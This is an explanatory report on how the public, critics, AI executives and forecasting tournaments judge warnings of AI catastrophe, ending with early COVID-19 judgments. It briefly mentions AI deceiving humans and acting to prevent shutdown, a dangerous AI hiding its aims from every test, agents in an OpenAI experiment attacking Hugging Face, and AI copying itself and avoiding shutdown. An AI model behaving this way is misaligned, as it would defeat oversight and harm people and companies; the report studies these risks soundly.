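Knowledge of AI is distinct from education. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that Americans who knew more about AI were more likely to consider its risks a good reason not to develop superhuman systems. However, people scored higher on the institute's knowledge test if they recognised that AI can deceive humans and can act to prevent its own shutdown. Those beliefs are themselves reasons to fear AI, so the result is partly due to how the test was scored.

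Fear of extinction also has little to do with people's political priorities. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The published figures imply that about 7% of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else. Because the figures are rounded, there may be no real difference. This fits the finding by Coleman and colleagues that people do not seem to base their priorities on the probabilities they state.

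For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. Most of the researchers work for organisations that want the public to demand action on AI. They suggest that people defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing the message. But Soares's listeners heard a very direct reminder of death, and many became more worried. It seems more likely that people can accept a warning of extinction without seeing anything they should do about it, whereas a parent who worries about a child's chatbot can act right away.

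### Three common objections

Many educated critics object less to the claim that AI could be catastrophic than to the attention it gets. In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026) reconstruct three arguments that are common in the media but little studied by academics. The first, which they call the Distraction Argument, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Critics who have made this argument include the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell and the former politician Nick Clegg. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) by asking why people should not care about both kinds of risk.

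The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments that tested whether fear of an AI catastrophe reduces concern about AI's present harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran them with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

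This is strong evidence against the idea that a frightening headline pushes other worries out of a reader's mind. But people can tell a survey that they are very worried about everything, while an editor has one front page and a foundation has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effect on funding and regulators as an open question. One way to answer it would be to count articles or grants before and after a prominent warning. Even if the critics were right about budgets, that would be a reason to talk less about extinction, but it would not change how likely extinction is.

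According to the Argument from Human Frailty, the danger comes from familiar human failings, such as careless engineers and greedy companies, and people can keep AI safe by dealing with those failings as they would in other industries. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may need to study extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter, and that advanced AI may pose problems that other technologies do not. A simpler reply is that corporate greed persists, so a danger that depends on it is not small.

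According to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, humanity will have several opportunities to stop a catastrophe before it happens. This is the strongest of the three arguments because it bears directly on how likely the catastrophe is. But several checkpoints make a catastrophe very unlikely only if they fail independently, and these may share a weakness. If there is a 10% chance that a dangerous AI can hide its aims from every test that people know how to run, and all the checkpoints rely on such tests, the chance that it gets past them all is at least 10%. A specialist and a critic could usefully argue about that figure, since it matters far more than the number of checkpoints.

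Swoboda and colleagues conclude that none of the three arguments gives a compelling reason to set the risk aside. But they chose arguments that are popular in the media, and a sceptic may have better ones, such as doubts about whether anyone can build AI that dangerous.

### What reviewers objected to

Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are useful for studying the three cues because reviewers have to give their reasons in writing. Few reviewers based their judgment on only one cue.

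The journalist James Ball relied heavily on who was giving the warning and how he sounded. *The end is nigh* (Ball, 2025), published in the Spectator, began by explaining why Yudkowsky deserves a hearing. Yudkowsky helped the founders of the AI company DeepMind meet their first funder, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Ball then connected Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction with an executive in a collapsed cryptocurrency business and with a cult that people have linked to several murders. Three of the nine paragraphs describe the book's parables and science-fiction scenario, mostly to mock them.

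The best paragraph in Ball's review is the only one that addresses the central argument. He says that the authors explain how easily a vastly superior AI could kill everyone but skip over how anyone would develop such an AI and why every safeguard would fail. He also argues that the proposed remedy, attacking other countries' data centres, could start a nuclear war. This is a serious objection to the remedy, but the danger may be real even if the only proposed remedy is terrible.

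The Washington Post's reviewer emphasised strangeness even more. The part of the review that the Las Vegas Review-Journal reprinted as *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* opens by comparing the world of AI to "an arcane religion". The reviewer mentions a notorious idea from Yudkowsky's online forum, in which a future AI punishes people who failed to help create it, but acknowledges that the book mostly leaves such ideas out. The reviewer calls the authors experts and summarises their case fairly clearly, but finds some of the predicted results unconvincing without explaining which step in the argument fails. Most of the criticism is of the book's tone and parables.

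By contrast, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, is mostly argument. The reviewer objects that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as both predicting and steering the world, which makes any intelligent system dangerous by definition. But a system can predict without steering, as Google Maps does when it predicts traffic it cannot clear. The reviewer adds that language models only predict, and that engineers use traditional methods to design the parts of an AI agent that set goals and make plans.

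This last claim has not held up well. In current agents the language model does much of the planning itself, and in the summer of 2026 agents in an OpenAI experiment attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reviewer's other main point has held up better. Markets and societies are so complex that even a very intelligent machine could not predict them precisely, and so might fail to control them. But it could cause a disaster without precise predictions, just as a person can release a virus without knowing who will catch it.

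Some reviewers acknowledged the pull of these cues. Euan Lawson, who edits a medical journal, the British Journal of General Practice, is a fairly clear example of a highly educated non-specialist. In his review *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Lawson (2025) admitted that writing down the book's message almost made him blush because it seemed so melodramatic. His embarrassment can easily be read as worry about what other doctors would think of him. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* argues that only the truth of the claim matters, and that a reviewer should resist the temptation to reflect on the author or the cultural moment.

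A reviewer could sympathize with the subject and still criticize the book. In *More Was Possible*, written for readers of the magazine Asterisk who might already know the debate, Collier complained that some examples don't quite make sense and that the authors never fully explain some of their premises. She objected to the argument as the book presents it, so a better book could resolve her complaints.

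Much of what reviewers disliked has little bearing on whether the warning is true. They are right to mention a dull parable about alien birds, because they have to tell people whether a book is worth reading, but a reader who wants to know whether to worry about AI should give it almost no weight. The comparison with religion is more relevant. The New York Times likened the book to Scientology, according to Marcus in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*. If Yudkowsky's admirers believe him out of loyalty, their number is not evidence that he is right. That is a reason to ignore them and look for people who reached a similar view independently.

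### When the companies asked for limits

Reviewers could treat Yudkowsky and Soares as eccentric outsiders, but people inside the AI companies had also warned of extinction. As Kestin and Soares note, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement that pollsters later put to American voters and Harvard undergraduates. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported in July that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a letter asking the American government for tools to slow AI down if necessary. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours, although they rarely agree on anything.

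At the end of November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the general pace of progress. He does not share Yudkowsky's conclusion. He thinks that people can build AI safely, and that a complete pause is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first.

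*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an Axios column headlined "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!", describes what the others asked for on the same day. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and wanted companies to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a British call for a global agreement that humans must always control AI. Amodei's plan included a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one.

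These speakers know more about AI than almost anyone, so critics questioned their motives instead. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would burden small companies with costs that large ones can afford. But Sacks also told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down without asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

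In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) had made a similar complaint about the September essay. He believed Amodei was sincere, but noted that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company. He expected evaluators with desks at Anthropic to end up applying for jobs there. Bank supervision works, he said, because governments require it. Amodei's November plan partly meets this objection, since it would make the evaluators a legal requirement. Karpf also thought nobody could read the essay neutrally, because whether readers see responsible leadership or a sales pitch depends on whether they trust Amodei.

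Goldman's test of interests is hard to apply here because a chief executive could gain or lose from his own warning. Suppose he would call for limits 80% of the time if the danger were real, and 40% of the time if it were not, because the rules would hurt his rivals either way. A listener who thought the danger was 10% likely to be real should then raise her estimate to about 18%. If the limits would hurt him so much that he would call for them only 10% of the time when the danger was not real, she should raise it to about 47%.

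Some of Amodei's proposals look more costly to Anthropic than others. As Sacks says, large companies can absorb the cost of audits. The wait of 60 to 90 days would mainly affect the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic, but if every rival has to wait too, the leader may keep its lead. A company's voluntary actions are better evidence. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed some releases and delayed training its next model by six weeks. They also cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Employees who own shares in these companies would probably lose money if training stopped.

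In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) wrote in National Review that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. A month earlier, Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that politicians saw AI leaders as a growing political liability, in a city that has always found Silicon Valley culturally strange.

Warnings about AI still sounded strange, but the strangeness was no longer only a reason to dismiss them. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, responds to Anthropic employees who had said online that AI might kill billions of people within a few years. Newport argues that nobody knows how to build such an AI and that it is many innovations away. He still wants someone to intervene, because he thinks that people who believe they are racing to create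 a digital god will behave recklessly on the way. He calls them "far too weird" to act reasonably. His confidence about the technology is harder to share since Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. But his position shows that a listener can reject the warning of extinction and still favour limits on the companies.

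Someone can accept the warning and still oppose Amodei's law. A company may try to profit from a real danger, so its interests are a better reason to distrust its choice of remedy than to dismiss the danger. A listener who discounts Yudkowsky because he is an outsider and Amodei because he is an insider should consider whose warning she would accept. If she would accept nobody's, testimony cannot change her mind, and she has to judge the arguments for herself.

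## Forecasting contests between generalists and specialists

Superforecasters earn the name by giving accurate probabilities in forecasting contests, mostly about world politics. They learn from the results how good their judgment is, which someone who judges a warning on its arguments seldom does. Like editors and judges, they usually have no training in virology or machine learning. But they are used to putting numbers on their beliefs and having a record of how they turned out, and they probably risk less than an editor does by calling a strange danger likely. They are therefore untypical of able non-specialists, but useful for showing what an outsider can do with practice, plenty of time and a reason to be accurate.

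Superforecasters' record covers only short periods. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, note that the average question stayed open for 214 days in one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters. They also cite a study of slow-moving political trends, in which experts still did better than simple base rates over 25 years but were much less accurate than over two years. A forecast for 2100 looks about three times as far ahead as those 25-year forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that ordinary forecasting contests are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because few short-term events reveal much about the long-term danger.

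### Four months of persuasion

The economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research first identified superforecasters, helped to design the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

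The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams of their own kind, so superforecasters talked only to other superforecasters. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams into mixed ones, and in the fourth, each mixed team saw the forecasts and reasoning of another.

Forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecasters, so the organisers offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting what other participants would say. Those predictions are easier to score, but their accuracy doesn't show that a participant is right about 2100, because someone whose own opinion is close to the average can predict the others well just by assuming they think as she does.

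The table shows median estimates for the period up to 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. In the two AI rows, the specialists are those who work on AI.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
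| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Knowledge of AI can't easily explain this pattern, and some people seem to expect catastrophes of any kind more than others do.

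Four months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing clues methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, since they faced no risk of being embarrassed by the correct answer. To support the second explanation, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

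The first of these findings need not indicate an error, because someone who expects the danger to come from machines that do not yet exist should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is harder to justify. It is the reverse of the error in the climate surveys, where people underestimated how many others shared their concern. The worried specialists may have spent much of their time with people who agreed with them.

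Some features of the tournament make the specialists' forecasts hard to interpret. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The specialists also dropped out more often (51% versus 19%). A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that specialists who agree to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas. This is plausible, but nobody tested the participants' personalities.

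The form of the question can also affect the answers. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in 10,000, than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought that specialists and superforecasters would be less affected, because most specialists already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even an effect a thousand times weaker would change an estimate by a factor of a thousand, so a figure such as 0.38% is only a rough sign of how worried someone is.

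### What the first results showed

By the middle of 2025, the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The greatest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and specialists 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated how well language models would do on three standard tests. On average, superforecasters had given these four results a probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

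If a reader initially trusted the two groups equally about the pace of AI, the olympiad result should raise her trust in the specialists' view from 50% to about 79%, because the result was about 3.7 times as likely on that view as on the superforecasters'. The other three results add less evidence than independent results would, because the same progress in language models contributed to all four. These results are not direct evidence about whether advanced AI would be dangerous.

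AI has since gone much further in mathematics. In a later survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to solve one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

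Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million.

In all these cases, superforecasters expected less change than specialists did. This made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology, and over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, neither group's members did better than a formula that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. These formulas were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The median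 of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's.

The organisers also asked educated members of the public the same questions. This group scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the middle of a group and its bottom 3%. They may have spent less time on their answers or had less practice with probabilities. Either way, most highly educated non-specialists have more in common with this sample than with superforecasters. An editor can still use superforecasters' conclusions, but if she dismisses a warning because they do, she is relying on a skill she probably doesn't have herself.

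Short-term accuracy had no clear relationship with opinions about long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. Thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of skill, so a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed. A few more years without a catastrophe will also provide little evidence about which group is right. If both groups spread their probability of an AI catastrophe evenly over the period to 2100, reaching 2030 safely should shift the odds between their views by only about 1%. Karger told 80,000 Hours, in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the two groups "might both be wrong".

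### Eight weeks on one question

Critics of the tournament thought its superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worrying about AI. Participants had dozens of questions to answer, and one participant wrote in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that the tournament was not designed for exploring particular disagreements in depth. He also thought most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning.

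In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the advice of staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The study appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

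The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history, and most of them questioned specialists in AI risk at three seminars. Each participant also had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, during which the pair summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

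Debate had very little effect on either side's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover for a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% while their average fell slightly, so they did not clearly move in either direction. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of its members lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of the language model GPT-4.

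Soares's audience at Harvard changed their views more in a single evening than these sceptics did. But the audience had chosen to hear him, whereas Rosenberg and colleagues selected the sceptics because they had already considered the question and remained unconvinced.

### What separated the two sides

Misunderstanding does not explain why the two sides disagreed. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments roughly as the other side did. People may summarize an argument well without fully understanding it, and some participants did complain that the other side had missed the point. Still, the participants spent 80 hours on the exercise, far more than almost any editor or minister will ever spend on a warning.

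Disagreement about the near future was also not the main source of the gap between the two groups. Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring them closer together. The best one they found was whether testers would conclude by then that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, but said that if it happened, she would raise her estimate of the chance of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance, and would become slightly less worried if it did not happen. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

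The longer-term forecasts are more revealing. In the table, "severe harm" means extinction, the death of half of humanity, or a very large fall in life satisfaction.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI does severe harm by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
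| AI does severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Both groups expected very capable AI this century and thought it about equally likely to go badly wrong eventually. They disagreed far more about how fast this would happen. Sceptics thought new technology spreads slowly, robots would lag behind software, and people would have time to notice problems and respond. The concerned participants expected a human-level AI to speed up research on its successors.

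The difficulty of killing every human accounts for part of the gap, but not most of it. When the question was about the death of 60% of humanity, the sceptics' estimate rose to 1%, still far below the concerned participants' 32%. The sceptics also doubted that an AI would want to harm people, because they thought hostile goals were a small part of the goals a machine might have. The concerned participants replied that an AI could kill people as a side effect of pursuing almost any goal.

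The two sides also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Both agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. Sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that humanity would die out after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it extraordinary to claim that humans would go on living safely beside something much cleverer than themselves.

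The two sides disagreed about what will happen if nobody does anything special, and this affected how they calculated the risk of extinction. One participant observed that sceptics multiply the chances of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people multiply the chances of the things that must go right for it to survive. Suppose someone has no idea about the individual steps and gives each of four a 50% chance. The risk of extinction is then about 6% by the first method and about 94% by the second.

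They also differed in how far they trusted arguments with several steps. The organisers asked what participants would think if, by 2030, most people who had considered the matter carefully agreed on a theoretical way to make AI safe. The median concerned participant would cut her estimate from 25% to 2%, but the sceptics would not change theirs, because they wanted to see what AI systems actually did. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project suggested that this difference might come from the positions themselves rather than from temperament, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while someone who predicts more of the same can point to the record.

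Both sides gave weight to their own peers' views. The most informative short-term question for the median sceptic was whether other superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, one of the two most informative questions was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers, including Soares, would halve their estimates. If that happened, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs.

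Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants were mostly treating their peers as a source of information, not simply following the crowd. But the same habit makes it very hard for the two sides to learn from each other, because neither trusts the other's reasoning. It can also keep a whole group wrong while each member waits for the others to change their minds.

Participants were not always good at predicting what would change their minds. Several members of the concerned group had expected new policies to make little difference, but lowered their estimates when politicians began to take an interest. When the group spent about ten minutes on a question about two deadly AI incidents before 2030, members generally said the incidents would make them much more worried. After they spent about an hour on a fuller version of the question, the median answer was that the incidents would make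 them less worried, although individual answers varied enormously.

### Two readings of the stalemate

Some people conclude that the argument for AI catastrophe is weak. In the discussion under the institute's summary, a superforecaster from the first tournament argued that supporters of a complicated argument should lose confidence in it if careful people with no particular reason for bias spend many hours on it and remain unconvinced. He added that people who work on AI safety have more at stake, because they may be among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. He did not claim that 0.1% was correct, and he thought that even a risk that small would justify spending much more on safety.

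Others replied that the organisers had chosen these sceptics for their scepticism, and that several of the concerned participants had equally good forecasting records. He conceded the point about selection, but noted that the superforecasters in the first tournament, who were not chosen for their views on AI, had not changed their minds either.

The sceptics' resistance is weaker evidence against the argument if such people rarely change their minds. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the argument is good, and that a bad argument would persuade the sceptics 10% of the time. If a good argument would persuade them 90% of the time, their resistance should lower her confidence to 10%. If a good argument would persuade them only half the time, her confidence should fall only to about 36%. The second assumption seems closer to the truth, because hardly anyone in either study changed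 their mind because of an argument. The sceptics' own arguments also failed to persuade the other side, which few people would take as proof that those arguments were weak.

The other reading is that the sceptics relied on base rates that do not apply to something new. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans drove large mammals to extinction on most continents. That is also a base rate, and it leads to a very different forecast from one based on how slowly people adopt new machines. The olympiad result partly supports this reading, since forecasters who expected gradual change were badly wrong about AI. But the same expectation was accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture, and many more technologies have disappointed people than have transformed the world. A generalist who assumes slow change will therefore usually be right, but will make the largest errors in the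 rare cases that matter most.

### Superforecasters and experts in 2026

The sceptics had said that events would persuade them more than theory, and later surveys suggest that superforecasters do respond to events. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI several times a year. In mid-2025 and spring 2026, it asked them how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) follows the people who answered both times. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap between them, while the public's average hardly changed.

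The superforecasters also expected AI to outperform most professionals slightly sooner than the experts did, with a median date of 2047 compared with 2050. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), they were more worried than the experts about smaller-scale accidents and attacks. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public.

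This agreement may partly come from a different choice of experts. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) includes economists, people from industry and think-tank researchers as well as computer scientists, whereas the concerned group of 2023 consisted of people already worried about AI. The experts' forecasts also depended heavily on how fast AI progresses. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow until 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid.

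Superforecasters who now expect faster progress may therefore come to expect more danger. But the two sides could agree on how soon AI will advance and still disagree about extinction. In 2023 both already thought AI would probably surpass people at most mental work by 2100, yet their estimates of the chance that it would end civilisation differed by a factor of more than 150.

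## Judgments made in the first months of COVID-19

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, but people could check early claims about COVID-19 within weeks. Pandemics had happened before, but hardly anyone alive could remember one that had closed schools and borders around the world. In January 2020, warnings of such a pandemic sounded alarmist to many educated people.

### January to mid-March 2020

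At the start of January, doctors in the Chinese city of Wuhan were treating a cluster of pneumonia cases that turned out to be caused by a new coronavirus. KFF Health News' *Many US Health Experts Underestimated the Coronavirus … Until It Was Too Late* recounts that on 7 January Daniel Lucey, an infectious disease specialist at Georgetown University, called it "Disease X", the World Health Organization (WHO) term for a new germ that could cause a devastating epidemic. On 20 January China confirmed that the virus spread between people. Five days later, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that each infected person passed it to 2.6 others on average. By the end of the month there were about 10,000 confirmed cases and 213 deaths, and the WHO had declared an emergency.

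Specialists knew how incomplete the figures were. Reuters' *Peak coronavirus?* (2020) reported on 7 February that the data had too many gaps to show when the epidemic would peak. On 10 February Fortune (2020) described modelling suggesting that the virus could infect about 500,000 people in Wuhan before it peaked. The authorities had counted 16,902 cases there.

Other specialists were reassuring. On 24 January William Schaffner, a professor of preventive medicine, called the risk to Americans "trivial" compared with flu. A podcast from JAMA, a leading medical journal, made the same comparison in its title on 18 February. As late as 2 March the vaccine developer Paul Offit said he could not imagine the virus doing a tenth of the damage flu does in the United States every year. Many journalists repeated these reassurances. Vox tweeted that the virus would not become a deadly pandemic, and The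 New York Times ran an article called "The pandemic panic".

On 20 February superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the WHO would report more than 200,000 cases a month later. The count was then about 76,000, and all but about 1,000 of them were in China, where the outbreak was slowing. For the total to pass 200,000 in time, cases outside China had to double about seven times, or once every four days. Cases grew that fast, and the total passed 200,000 on 19 March, according to Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020).

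The superforecasters were slow to change their minds. The Winton Centre's *New blog* notes that two weeks after the 3% forecast they saw no reason to revise it. On 13 March, with a week to go and 125,288 cases reported, they still gave only a 13% chance that the total would exceed 200,000, according to Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020). According to the commentary with that forecast, the total would reach about 190,000 at the current rate, but growth could speed up. About 81,000 of the cases were in China, where the outbreak had almost stopped, so the number elsewhere was growing much faster than the total.

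One bad miss does not show that the superforecasters were poor judges, since about three in every hundred events that a good forecaster rates at 3% should happen. The question was also about how quickly officials would count cases. Someone could, without contradiction, have given 3% to 200,000 cases by 20 March and a much higher probability to a severe pandemic by December. But few forecasters seem to have expected anything like what followed. Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) asked on 21 February how many deaths the WHO would report by 1 June. The count entered the range "more than 5,500" on 15 March and had reached about 370,000 by 1 June.

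Investors may have seen some danger in mid-February, even though people often cite the record highs American share prices reached then as a sign that they saw none. If investors thought there was a 10% chance of a pandemic that would cut share prices by 30%, this should have lowered prices by only 3%, a change that other news could easily hide.

### A two-minute reply

On 4 February a friend emailed Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, to ask how much to worry about the virus. Aaronson, who had given it no thought until then, replied two minutes later that the risk from ordinary flu was "much much greater" for now, but that the virus was worth watching. He published the exchange on 30 March as an apology, after both of the friend's parents had caught COVID-19. The email quoted in Aaronson's *On "armchair epidemiology"* shows what he thought at the time, but he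 explained it only afterwards, when hindsight could affect his account.

Aaronson mainly blames his trust in "mainstream, reasonable, balanced" authorities. He had always followed them outside his own field, and he says this had generally served him well. This is the most convincing explanation of the email, because in two minutes he could do little more than repeat what he had picked up. Schaffner and others were publicly comparing the virus to flu at the time.

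He also blames his fear of ridicule. This explains the email less well, since his friend wrote privately and wanted to know about any danger. Ridicule may have affected him indirectly, by discouraging the people he listened to from sounding worried. A commenter on his post gave an example of such ridicule. At a faculty lunch in mid-February, the commenter had supported cancelling a large physics conference planned for March. Several colleagues laughed, and the head of the department accused the commenter of "fear-mongering" in front of everyone. The organisers cancelled the conference at the end of the month.

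The strangeness of the danger seems to have affected what Aaronson did more than what he believed. By mid-to-late February his friends had convinced him that millions of people might die, and he said so on Facebook, but he didn't feel any urgency for a few more weeks. Another commenter changed an estimate because it seemed too strange. On 9 March this commenter reasoned that everyone in the United States would catch the virus and 1% would die, which makes about 3 million deaths. That sounded crazy, so the commenter publicly predicted 30,000. The actual toll for 2020 was about 380,000. The first figure was about eight times too high and the second about 13 times too low, so the adjustment made the estimate slightly worse in proportion. The first figure also assumed that nobody would do anything to slow the virus.

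### Waiting for proof

In Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, Scott Alexander argues that people like Aaronson could not have been expected to predict the pandemic, since superforecasters and the stock market missed it too. In his view, journalists and officials handled uncertainty badly. They treated a pandemic as a new idea they could ignore until someone proved it, when they should have asked how likely it was and what precautions would cost. He would ask any journalist who relayed experts' reassurance what probability the experts gave. If it was 10%, he says, the headline should have been that there was a 10% chance of a devastating pandemic.

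Suppose a severe pandemic has a 10% chance of occurring and would kill 400,000 Americans in its first year. For $10 billion, the government could expand testing and stockpile masks, which would prevent 80,000 of those deaths. It would pay this whether or not the pandemic came. For $1 trillion, it could close schools and businesses and prevent 200,000 deaths. American agencies often value preventing a death at roughly $10 million. We can use that figure to calculate how likely the pandemic must be for each measure to be worth its cost.

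| Measure | Cost | Deaths prevented if the pandemic comes | Expected deaths prevented at 10% | Cost per expected death prevented | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and stockpiles | $10 billion | 80,000 | 8,000 | $1.25 million | 1.25% |
| Closing schools and businesses | $1 trillion | 200,000 | 20,000 | $50 million | 50% |

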